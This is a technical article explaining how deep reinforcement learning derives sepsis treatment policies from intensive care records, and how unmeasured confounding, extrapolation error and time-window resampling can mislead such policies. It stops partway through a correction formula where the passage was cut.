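# Learning treatment policies from confounded health records with deep reinforcement learning

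## Treatment policies, health records and confounding

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situation at the next. Much of medicine has this form, and researchers have used reinforcement learning to derive treatment policies from hospital records. A treatment policy is a rule that selects the next treatment based on the patient's record so far. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many thousands of adjustable numbers, produces the rule. Hospital records show which treatments clinicians gave and what happened to the patients afterwards, but often not why clinicians chose those treatments. Without that reason, a system can wrongly attribute the reason's effect on the outcome to the treatment.

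Sepsis care has become the usual test case. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatment in intensive care. Among the 31 that used reinforcement learning, the most common subject was the two treatments that support circulation in sepsis, which ten studies covered.

### Sepsis as a series of decisions

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In septic shock, the circulation also fails and the risk of death is higher. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, close to a third of all deaths worldwide. That was a pandemic year,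 and the estimate depends partly on how researchers read the records, since it includes deaths in which nobody had coded sepsis but infection and organ failure together implied it. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) gives 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, from data published in 2020.

Besides drugs against the infection, patients in shock receive intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs. Vasopressors can deprive tissues of blood and usually require an intensive care bed. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, recommends starting with at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about two litres for a 70 kg adult), then giving vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The panel graded the evidence as low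 certainty for the fluid dose and very low for the order of treatments. For patients who still have poor circulation after that, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital.

The ARISE FLUIDS trial (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) has since compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 1,000 adults with early septic shock to restricted fluid with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Over the next six hours, the median patient received 500 ml of fluid in the early-vasopressor group and 1,500 ml in the later-vasopressor group. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the later-vasopressor group. Peter Jones, who led the study in New Zealand, concluded in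 MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient.

The average outcomes may be equal because the dose matters little within this range, or because some patients benefit from more fluid and others are harmed by about as much. In the second case, a policy that gave each patient the better dose would save lives. Researchers who develop learned treatment policies hope the second explanation is true, but the trial's main result does not settle which one is.

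Trials also could not test every alternative. The trial protocol had clinicians reassess each patient at least hourly for six hours. Deciding each hour whether to give more fluid already allows 64 possible treatment sequences, even without considering how much fluid to give or whether to use vasopressors. Each dose also changes the blood pressure that clinicians use to make the next decision.

### States, actions and rewards

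In reinforcement learning, the state, sₜ, is the patient's recorded condition at step t, such as blood pressure, lactate, urine output and age. The action, aₜ, is the treatment that follows, such as doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward, rₜ, is a number that scores the result. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a common reward for sepsis: +100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step.

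A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 ten steps from now counts as about 90. The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Someone who knew the best policy's Q-function could treat well by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

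The choice of reward is a medical judgement, and a poor choice can harm patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a reward based only on hitting blood pressure targets could produce a policy that overdoses patients with vasopressors.

The standard framework also assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Riachi and colleagues do not consider this restrictive, since the state can summarise the patient's whole history. Their argument holds only for recorded history, because a summary of the record cannot include facts that were never entered.

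In most famous applications of reinforcement learning, such as games, the algorithm learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) describes a common scheme in which the algorithm usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally takes a random one, to gather experience of every option. In a hospital, this would mean occasionally withholding vasopressors from a patient in shock to observe the effect. Clinical trials do experiment on patients, but under tight conditions. The ARISE FLUIDS investigators, for example, compared two strategies that experts already considered reasonable, excluded patients whom clinicians judged unsuitable, and had an independent committee monitor safety.

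Hospitals therefore need offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of past decisions. The clinicians who produced the records made these decisions, and their treatment pattern is called the behaviour policy. They did not choose treatments at random, and the algorithm cannot try a promising treatment to check whether it works.

### Confounding by indication

In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, severely ill patients with sepsis may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. An analysis that ignores how ill they were will associate early fluids with bad outcomes. This is called confounding by indication, which arises because sicker patients receive more treatment.

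Statisticians state the problem precisely using potential outcomes. For a single decision, let Y*(1) be the outcome a patient would have with early fluids and Y*(0) the outcome the same patient would have without them. The effect of treatment on that patient is Y*(1) − Y*(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each patient either gets early fluids or does not. The quantity of interest is the population average of Y*(1) minus the population average of Y*(0). The difference we can compute directly from records is the average outcome among patients who got early fluids minus the average among those who did not. It equals the quantity of interest when the two groups were alike before treatment, but sepsis patients who get early fluids differ from those who do not.

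If the record contains everything that made the groups differ, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. Bias remains when there is an unmeasured confounder, which is a cause of both the treatment choice and the outcome that is missing from the data the model uses.

Repeated decisions complicate adjustment for confounding even when the record is complete. Low blood pressure at noon is a reason to give a vasopressor at noon, but it is also partly a result of what the patient received at ten. Ignoring the noon reading leaves confounding in place, while adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the effect of the earlier treatment. Methods that avoid both problems exist, and they make a difference in practice. Smit and colleagues plotted results from sixteen intensive care studies that had adjusted first for patients' initial condition alone, and then also for confounders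 that changed under treatment. The estimated effect switched direction in three of the studies and moved noticeably in ten more.

### Three assumptions

Learning the effect of a policy from observational data requires three assumptions, which Wang and Tom (2026) set out formally in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Here, Hₜ is the recorded history up to decision t, including past treatments; Aₜ is the treatment at that decision; Ā is the full sequence of treatments a patient actually had; and Y*(ā) is the outcome the patient would have under the sequence ā.

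Consistency links the two kinds of outcome:

Y = Y*(ā) whenever Ā = ā.

The recorded outcome is assumed to be the potential outcome for the treatment the patient received. This assumption can fail when one label covers different treatments. If "one litre of fluid" means a rapid infusion in some patients and a slow drip in others, Y*(one litre) has no single value. Wang and Tom add the condition that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which could fail when intensive care beds are short. Data help only a little in checking these conditions. An analyst can look for different versions of a treatment if the record distinguishes them, but otherwise has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the ward.

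Overlap, which many statisticians call positivity, requires that

P(Aₜ = a | Hₜ = h) > 0

for every history h that occurs and every treatment a that the policy may recommend for it. In words, clinicians must sometimes have given that treatment to similar patients. Riachi and colleagues point to a gap of this kind in sepsis data: the records contain no course of illness in which clinicians left severe sepsis untreated, so no algorithm can learn from them how badly that would go. Overlap is the assumption that data can best check, since an analyst can look for treatments that certain patients never received. The check is imperfect. With dozens of measurements per patient hardly any two histories match, so "similar" depends on a model of the behaviour policy.

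Sequential ignorability requires that

Aₜ ⊥ O* | Hₜ,

where O* stands for all of a patient's potential outcomes and ⊥ means statistical independence. Among patients with the same recorded history, the treatment choice must be unrelated to how each would fare under each option. Other names for it are "no unmeasured confounding" and "exchangeability". It fails if a doctor sees something that worries them, treats more aggressively because of it, and does not record it. The records alone cannot confirm this assumption, however many there are, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. Investigators who randomise treatment at every decision get it by design. Everyone else has to defend it with medical knowledge, or work out how far their conclusions would shift if it were false.

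Researchers often don't discuss the assumptions their conclusions depend on. Smit and colleagues found that 25 of the 79 studies they reviewed never mentioned sequential ignorability and 54 never mentioned overlap. Seven addressed all three assumptions. Studies that used reinforcement learning generally mentioned the assumptions less often than the others, although their conclusions depend on them just as much.

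### What the records contain

Electronic health records from intensive care are more detailed than most medical data, and include vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures over the course of treatment. But sequential ignorability depends on whether they include the information that clinicians acted on.

The sepsis guideline points to confounders that a model may not observe. It allows clinicians to start vasopressors together with fluid, without waiting, in unstable shock, which it tells them to recognise by very low blood pressure and a physical examination for mottled skin, an ashen look and an altered mental state. Blood pressure is in every intensive care record, but skin colour may appear only in a nurse's note or not at all, so a model that takes only numerical fields as input will miss it. A decision to limit care may be another such confounder. A patient who has declined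 aggressive treatment will receive less of it and is more likely to die, so unless the model has that decision as an input, less treatment will look more dangerous than it is.

The timing of measurements is also informative, because clinicians order tests when they are worried. A missing lactate value, for example, may mean that the patient looked well. Wang and Tom's basic set-up assumes shared decision times, error-free measurements, and no deaths or dropouts during follow-up, but intensive care records meet none of these conditions.

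Much of the research relies on a few public databases of anonymised records. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, comes from a single hospital in Boston. The eICU database pools records from many hospitals across the United States, and AmsterdamUMCdb comes from a university hospital in the Netherlands. MIMIC is the most widely used. Smit and colleagues counted 24 studies that used its third version, MIMIC-III, 18 of them in reinforcement learning, compared with four for eICU and three for AmsterdamUMCdb. The AI Clinician, the best-known learned policy for sepsis, was also trained on MIMIC-III.

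Open data let other researchers check a result, and they also allow large samples. The median reinforcement learning study had 9,782 patients, compared with 1,498 for studies using older statistical methods. But a larger sample does not make up for a variable that is missing for every patient. And when so many studies use one source, they reflect the same clinicians' habits and the same gaps in the data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

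### The statistical tradition

Statisticians, who call a treatment policy a dynamic treatment regime, worked on this problem long before deep learning was applied to it. In 1986 James Robins published a method for studying exposures that continue over time, such as those of factory workers, where the healthiest stay in the job longest and so accumulate the most exposure. This work led to the "G methods", a family of techniques for handling the feedback between treatment and confounders described above. Susan Murphy's 2003 paper *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* and a 2004 chapter by Robins then addressed how to find the best regime, rather than how to estimate the effects of a given one.

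The search works backwards from the last decision. Wang and Tom illustrate it with 500 simulated patients who each face two decisions to treat or not. One measurement precedes each decision, L₁ the first and L₂ the second, and a higher final outcome is better. The analyst first regresses the final outcome on the patient's history and the second treatment. The estimated benefit of that treatment is 479.88 − 1.54 × L₂, so the rule is to treat when L₂ is below about 312, where the benefit is positive. The analyst then replaces each patient's outcome with the one the regression predicts had the second decision followed this rule, and repeats the regression for the first decision. The resulting rule is to treat when L₁ is below about 204.

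This is Q-learning, and computer scientists independently developed a method of the same name. Smit and colleagues note that under certain conditions it is algebraically equivalent to one of Robins's G methods. Statistics and reinforcement learning differ more in practice than in logic. Statisticians tended to use small models and state their assumptions, while reinforcement learning researchers used flexible models and large datasets and often left their assumptions unstated.

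### Two meanings of interpretability cost

The policy in the simulated example consists of two thresholds, so a clinician can read it in a few seconds and object to it. But this simplicity can make the first regression inaccurate, because that regression has to predict the result of a later choice between treating and not treating, and the result bends where the better option changes. Wang and Tom show that a straight line can fit such a curve badly even when the model for the final decision is exactly right. A neural network can fit the curve, but it doesn't produce thresholds that a clinician could read.

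"Interpretability cost" can therefore mean either the transparency a hospital loses by adopting a deep model or the performance it loses by insisting on an interpretable policy. With a deep model, clinicians can no longer see the whole decision rule, so they have more trouble noticing when the model has learned a reason for treatment as if it were an effect of treatment. An interpretable policy is one whose whole rule a clinician can read, such as a short tree or list. Wang and Tom describe tree-based and list-based methods as attempts to ease this tension by using flexible models for estimation and producing a simple rule.

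A network is clearly harder to interpret than two thresholds, but it is more difficult to measure how much worse the thresholds perform. Researchers must estimate how patients would have fared under each policy, usually from the same records used to train both. If those records omit a confounder, some of the network's apparent advantage may come from fitting the bias more closely.

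## How a deep network learns a treatment policy from hospital records

A learning algorithm needs a sequence of steps, each with a state, an action and a reward, but hospital records do not come in that form. Researchers have to decide which patients to include, how to divide up time, which measurements to keep and which doses to treat as the same. Most sepsis studies adopted these decisions from the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. Its developers estimated that its policy would outperform clinicians. Critics have disputed that estimate, but later systems kept much of the design.

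### Choosing patients and dividing up time

The developers selected adults in MIMIC-III who had a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. They counted an infection as suspected if clinicians had prescribed antibiotics and sent a sample for culture, and they used the earlier of those two events as the onset of sepsis. These criteria gave 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units in the Boston hospital. They tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units, from the larger private collection behind the public eICU database.

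They excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because decisions in those cases no longer aim at survival. As a proxy for withdrawal, they used patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. This removes some of the confounding from decisions to limit care, but it misses patients who declined vasopressors from the start. Because the rule also depends on the outcome, it removes patients who died soon after coming off vasopressors but keeps those who survived, which could make stopping the drug look safer than it was.

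For each MIMIC-III patient, the developers took data from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it and divided this period into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient. They extracted 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. If a variable had several readings in one window, they averaged them (heart rate, for example) or added them up (urine output). If it had none, they carried the last value forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps with values from similar records. The processed data therefore don't show whether a lactate value came from a test that a doctor ordered out of worry or from this gap-filling.

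### The AI Clinician's table

The AI Clinician chose treatments without a neural network. A clustering algorithm sorted the patient windows into 750 groups by how similar their measurements were, and each group became one state. Death and discharge were two more states, and a patient's sequence ended at either one. The developers avoided using more than 1,000 groups because many would then have held very few patients.

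An action combined the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a window. Each drug had five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses clinicians gave, which makes 25 combinations. The top fluid level covered everything above 530 ml in four hours, so 600 ml and two litres counted as the same treatment. This makes the consistency assumption less plausible, because it requires each label to stand for one treatment. The cut-offs also vary between studies. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) started its top level at 500 ml per hour, or two litres in four hours.

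The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. The developers then estimated how patients move between states by counting:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of times clinicians gave treatment a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the patient was in state s′ one window later. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From these probabilities the computer found the best policy by policy iteration: it started from a random policy, calculated the value of each state under it, switched every state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated this until nothing changed. The developers built 500 such models from different random selections of patients and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate on held-out data.

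A table like this is easy to inspect but coarse. It has 750 × 25 = 18,750 cells, and the 13,666 training admissions supply at most about 246,000 windows, or 13 per cell on average. Cells for unusual doses have far fewer. Patients in the same cell can also differ in ways that mattered to their doctors, including ways shown in the original records.

### Replacing the table with a network

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced a 2016 workshop version of the table with a neural network. The paper appeared before the AI Clinician's journal article. The network takes a patient's 47 measurements directly as input and estimates a Q-value for each of the 25 dose combinations. Two patients with slightly different blood pressures no longer have to share a state, and the network can still apply what it learned from one to the other.

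Training relies on Q-learning, which updates an estimate after each recorded step from state s to state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The target, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state. Suppose the current estimate is 40, the best estimate for the next state is 60, the patient is still in hospital (so r = 0), α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The new estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 60, or about 41.9. Over many passes through the data, the estimates for earlier decisions come to reflect survival at the end of the stay.

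A network has no separate cell to update. Training instead adjusts all of its parameters, θ, to reduce the deep Q-learning loss, which is the average over recorded steps of

[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]².

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters that the program refreshes from time to time. Without this copy, every adjustment to the parameters would also move the target, and training could become unstable. The last step of a stay has no next state, so its target is the final reward.

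Raghu and colleagues made two further changes to the standard network. Their network calculates the value of the patient's condition separately from the advantage of each treatment, since a patient close to discharge will probably do well on any dose. It also uses the current parameters to pick the best next treatment and the older copy to score it, so it overestimates the value of treatments less. The network is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

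In that version, the only reward came at the end of the stay. A second paper by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), added smaller rewards during the stay, based on changes in the SOFA score and in lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death. A two-point rise in SOFA lowered the reward by 0.25, and a one-unit rise in lactate lowered it by about 1.5. These intermediate rewards speed up learning, but their sizes reflect a judgement about how much a laboratory value matters compared with organ failure. Raghu and colleagues also warn that factors missing from the 48 inputs could act as confounders.

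### Why rare treatments look too good

The maximum in the Q-learning target tends to overestimate a state's value when the estimates are noisy. Suppose all 25 treatments in a state have a true value of 50, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The average estimate is still 50, but the highest of the 25 will be around 70. Q-learning uses that highest estimate as the value of the state and passes it back to earlier decisions. Treatments that clinicians rarely gave have the noisiest estimates, so they often have the highest ones.

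Networks make this worse because they return a Q-value for every action. A table can leave a cell blank if no patient in that state ever received a high vasopressor dose, as the AI Clinician's table did for rare transitions. A network instead estimates the value of that dose by extrapolating from patients who may have little in common with this one. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An offline algorithm cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action and observing the result.

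Experiments with a simulated one-legged robot demonstrated the problem. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot while the data was being collected. The copy that didn't control the robot did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a trained expert's movements. It soon began choosing movements the expert never made, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

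In the sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues, the network's doses differed from clinicians' doses for patients with SOFA scores above 15, and patients whose care matched its advice did not have the lowest mortality. The researchers suggested that the network had too few patients this ill to learn from, and advised against relying on it for such patients.

### Conservative and batch-constrained learning

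Batch-constrained Q-learning deals with the problem by banning rare treatments. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave a version for a fixed menu of actions, which suits the 25 dose combinations. A second model, G(a | s), estimates how often clinicians choose each treatment in a given state. The algorithm may then consider treatment a only if

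G(a | s) / maxₐ′ G(a′ | s) > τ.

If clinicians gave the most common dose to 40% of similar patients and the threshold τ is 0.3, the algorithm excludes any dose that fewer than 12% (0.3 × 40%) received. It applies this rule both when calculating targets and when recommending a treatment. With τ at 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it copies the clinicians' most common choice. On Atari games, using ten million recorded moves from a single partially trained player, it matched or beat that player's performance with the player's random moves removed, while the other methods in the comparison did worse.

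Conservative Q-learning allows every treatment but lowers the estimates of poorly supported ones. In the form that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training minimises the usual squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the average of

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec),

where a_rec is the treatment on record. The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so reducing the penalty pushes that value down. The second term pushes up the value of what clinicians did. If a rare dose has an estimate of 70 and the usual dose 50, nearly all the downward pressure falls on the rare dose. It keeps its high estimate only if the recorded outcomes support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

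Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough λ, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. By their formula, quadrupling the number of records of each state halves the required λ, and with unlimited data any positive λ is enough.

That result also shows that these methods address errors from scarce data. They do not correct for confounding. Suppose doctors often give high vasopressor doses because of mottled skin, which is not among the model's inputs. High doses are then common in the data, so the estimate of their value is precise, but it is too low because the patients who received them were sicker. Batch-constrained learning would not exclude these doses, and conservative learning would adjust their estimated value very little.

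Fujimoto and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best policy for a process whose transition probabilities, P̂(s′ | s, a), are estimated by counting transitions in that dataset. P̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients in state s who moved to s′ after clinicians chose a. Choosing a treatment well requires the share who would move to s′ if everyone in state s received a, and the two shares differ when clinicians chose a for a reason that s omits. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit because it assumes that the recorded transitions are a fair sample of what each action does. Staying close to normal practice may limit the damage from a confounded estimate, but neither method bounds that damage.

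### Summarising the patient's history

A single window describes a patient poorly, because a blood pressure of 65 means something different after six hours of decline than after six hours of recovery. Deep systems therefore often include an encoder, a network that compresses the record so far into a list of numbers used as the state.

Raghu and colleagues tried a simple form, an autoencoder, which squeezes the 47 measurements through a narrower layer and learns to reconstruct them. It simplifies the input but still covers only one window. Sun and Tang used a recurrent network, which updates its summary as each window arrives:

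zₖ = f(zₖ₋₁, oₖ, aₖ₋₁).

oₖ holds the 38 measurements from window k, aₖ₋₁ is the previous treatment, and zₖ is a list of 128 numbers. The encoder was trained to reconstruct the current measurements from zₖ and to predict the next ones from zₖ and the treatment that followed. The Q-network takes zₖ as its input.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes all past windows together and learns how much weight to give each. This makes it easier to connect a decision to something that happened many windows ago. Some transformer policies also drop the Q-function. A decision transformer learns to predict the clinician's next treatment from the history and the eventual return. At the bedside, it takes a high return as input and outputs the treatment that tended to go with it. That treatment may have accompanied good outcomes because healthier patients received it,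 so confounding can affect this method too.

A better encoder can recover confounders in the recorded history, such as a falling trend in blood pressure, but not unrecorded ones. Clinicians also cannot read the 128 numbers it outputs the way they can read a list of measurements.

### Readings that already contain the treatment

Time windows can introduce errors even when the hospital recorded everything. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at noon, a nurse starts a vasopressor at half past twelve, and later readings are 75 and 77. The average from noon to four o'clock is 69. If researchers use this average as the state and pair it with the vasopressor from the same window, the data show a patient with acceptable blood pressure who was given a vasopressor, because the state already includes the drug's effect. At the bedside, the policy would have to choose a treatment using only the reading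 of 55.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) call this look-ahead bias in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. The AI Clinician's developers checked for a related problem, that some laboratory results would not have reached the doctor in time. They moved results from slow tests, such as blood counts and kidney function, four hours later in their test data, and the policy's estimated value barely changed. But they did not shift vital signs, which respond to vasopressors within minutes.

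The usual fix is to shift the data by one step, so that the state uses readings up to the end of one window and the action is the treatment in the next. This keeps the treatment from affecting the state that is supposed to precede it. Sun and Tang lay out their data this way.

However, the shift can make a drug appear to cause the problem it was meant to treat. In the example, the state would now come from the readings between eight o'clock and noon, when the patient's blood pressure may have been normal. The reading of 55 that prompted the vasopressor falls in the same window as the drug, so it becomes part of the next state. The data would then show a stable patient who had low blood pressure after receiving a vasopressor.

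Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Among 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases where a high glucose reading led to an increase in insulin, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 where a low reading led to a reduction or a stop, after a median of 8 minutes. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so the shift reversed their order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. This is consistent with the short delays, since a response 14 minutes after a reading taken at a random moment in a four-hour window has a 94% chance of falling in the same window.

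Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low glucose values, since a low reading and a high reading can average to a normal value, and it merged separate insulin decisions into one.

These errors are a form of confounding. The noon blood pressure influenced the treatment and also helps predict the patient's outcome, but the state omits it. It is therefore an unmeasured confounder for the model, even though the hospital measured it. Researchers can restore it by going back to the original timestamps, which they can't do for a doctor's unrecorded impression.

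### Choosing the length of a window

Four-hour time steps became standard largely because later studies copied earlier ones. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one tried both. Sun and Tang ran the first controlled comparison, using 18,377 stays in MIMIC-III and steps of one, two, four and eight hours. For each step length, they trained an encoder and a batch-constrained policy. They then tested every policy on data at all four lengths, converting its doses where necessary.

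The researchers scored the policies by importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's value from old records by giving more weight to patients whose care resembled what the policy would choose. Survival earned 100 and death 0, so a score can be read as a survival percentage. Clinicians scored 94.09. The table gives results on the one-hour data for policies that used the more stable model of clinicians' behaviour. The effective sample size is roughly the number of stays that still contribute to the estimate after weighting, out of about 2,750 in the test set.

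| Policy's time step | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47–97.90) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12–97.98) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03–99.39) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60–96.42) | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable across test settings. The evidence is weak. The intervals overlap, and on eight-hour data the one-, two- and eight-hour policies were nearly identical. The four-hour policy has the highest score in the table, but that score is based on the equivalent of 26 stays. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because each stay contains more decisions on which the policy and the clinicians can disagree, so fewer patients received treatment that matches the policy throughout.

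The researchers also note that their learned policies chose doses very differently from clinicians, which may limit their use in practice. Because all the scores come from data in fixed windows, an error created by the windows can affect both the policy and its evaluation.

### A simulated trial of resampling

Frost and colleagues avoided that problem by testing policies on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, whose outcomes they could observe in a simulator. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies for some insulin research. The training data came from the decisions of a trained but imperfect algorithm, which took the clinician's place and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours.

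The researchers prepared these data with the original timing, as a decision every ten minutes, and in windows of two or four hours. They trained three offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on each version and ran each training 50 times. They then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

With the original timing, conservative Q-learning and a related method, implicit Q-learning, clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original timing. Conservative learning did not prevent this, because the misleading patterns were common in the data.

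The researchers also estimated each policy's performance from the training data alone, as most hospital studies have to. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a Q-function for one fixed policy and uses it to estimate the policy's value. The estimates were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing. On data grouped into time windows, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital relying on those estimates could have started a trial of a policy that was worse than current care.

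It is uncertain how far this carries over to sepsis. The simulated clinician's decisions were about 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour window combined three or four of them, and the gap between decisions did not depend on the patient's condition. Real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them, and sepsis involves many more measurements than glucose control. But resampling data into regular intervals is common. Frost and colleagues found it in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, and 45 of the 50 had evaluated their policies only on historical records.

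Researchers can avoid fixed windows by treating each actual decision as a step and recording the time until the next one. This is a semi-Markov decision process, which Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought to offline learning in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. The Q-learning target becomes

r + γ^Δt maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where Δt is the time between the two decisions and r includes all rewards in between. Frost and colleagues used this method for their best-performing policies. It keeps a low reading ahead of the dose it prompted, and it requires researchers to identify when clinicians made a decision. That is easy when a nurse changes an infusion rate. It is harder when a doctor examines the patient, decides to leave the dose alone and writes nothing down.

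## How an unrecorded reason for treatment misleads the learner

An impression that a doctor never writes down can make a helpful drug look harmful. Imagine 1,000 patients whose records put them in the same state. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors can tell which at the bedside, but the record does not include it. A drug cuts deaths from 60% to 50% in severe patients and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

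| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Deaths among treated | 200 | 10 | 210 (42%) |
| Untreated patients | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Deaths among untreated | 60 | 80 | 140 (28%) |

A learning algorithm can use only the last column. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimated value is 16 for treating (58 − 42) and 44 for not treating (72 − 28), so the learned policy withholds the drug.

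Of these patients, 30% would die if doctors treated everyone, 40% would die if they treated no one, and 35% die under current care. The learned policy has an estimated death rate of 28%, seven points lower than current care, but its actual death rate would be 40%, five points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Learned sepsis policies have shown a similar pattern. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that its learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so options that doctors rarely tried looked better. Hidden severity explains only part of this, because SOFA is calculated from recorded measurements. The records also had almost no untreated patients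 this ill, so extrapolation error may also have contributed.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, point to sepsis studies in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well compared with current practice, using the same evaluation methods that researchers used to support their learned policies. Confounding by indication would produce this result, although small samples could too.

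### Observing a treatment and setting it

A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome among patients in state s who received treatment a. If Y is the outcome and u is the hidden factor, here severity, that average is

E[Y | s, a] = Σᵤ E[Y | s, a, u] P(u | s, a).

To choose a treatment, a doctor needs the average outcome if everyone in the state received it. Researchers mark this with the word "do":

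E[Y | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[Y | s, a, u] P(u | s).

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias to the difference between P(u | s, a) and P(u | s). In the example, 80% of treated patients are severe, so the network learns a death rate of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42%. Only half of all patients in the state are severe, so the death rate from treating everyone is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30%. The two rates agree if doctors' choices do not depend on severity, or if severity does not affect the outcome.

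Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, gives the correction that would remove the bias. It multiplies each patient's outcome by

π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u),

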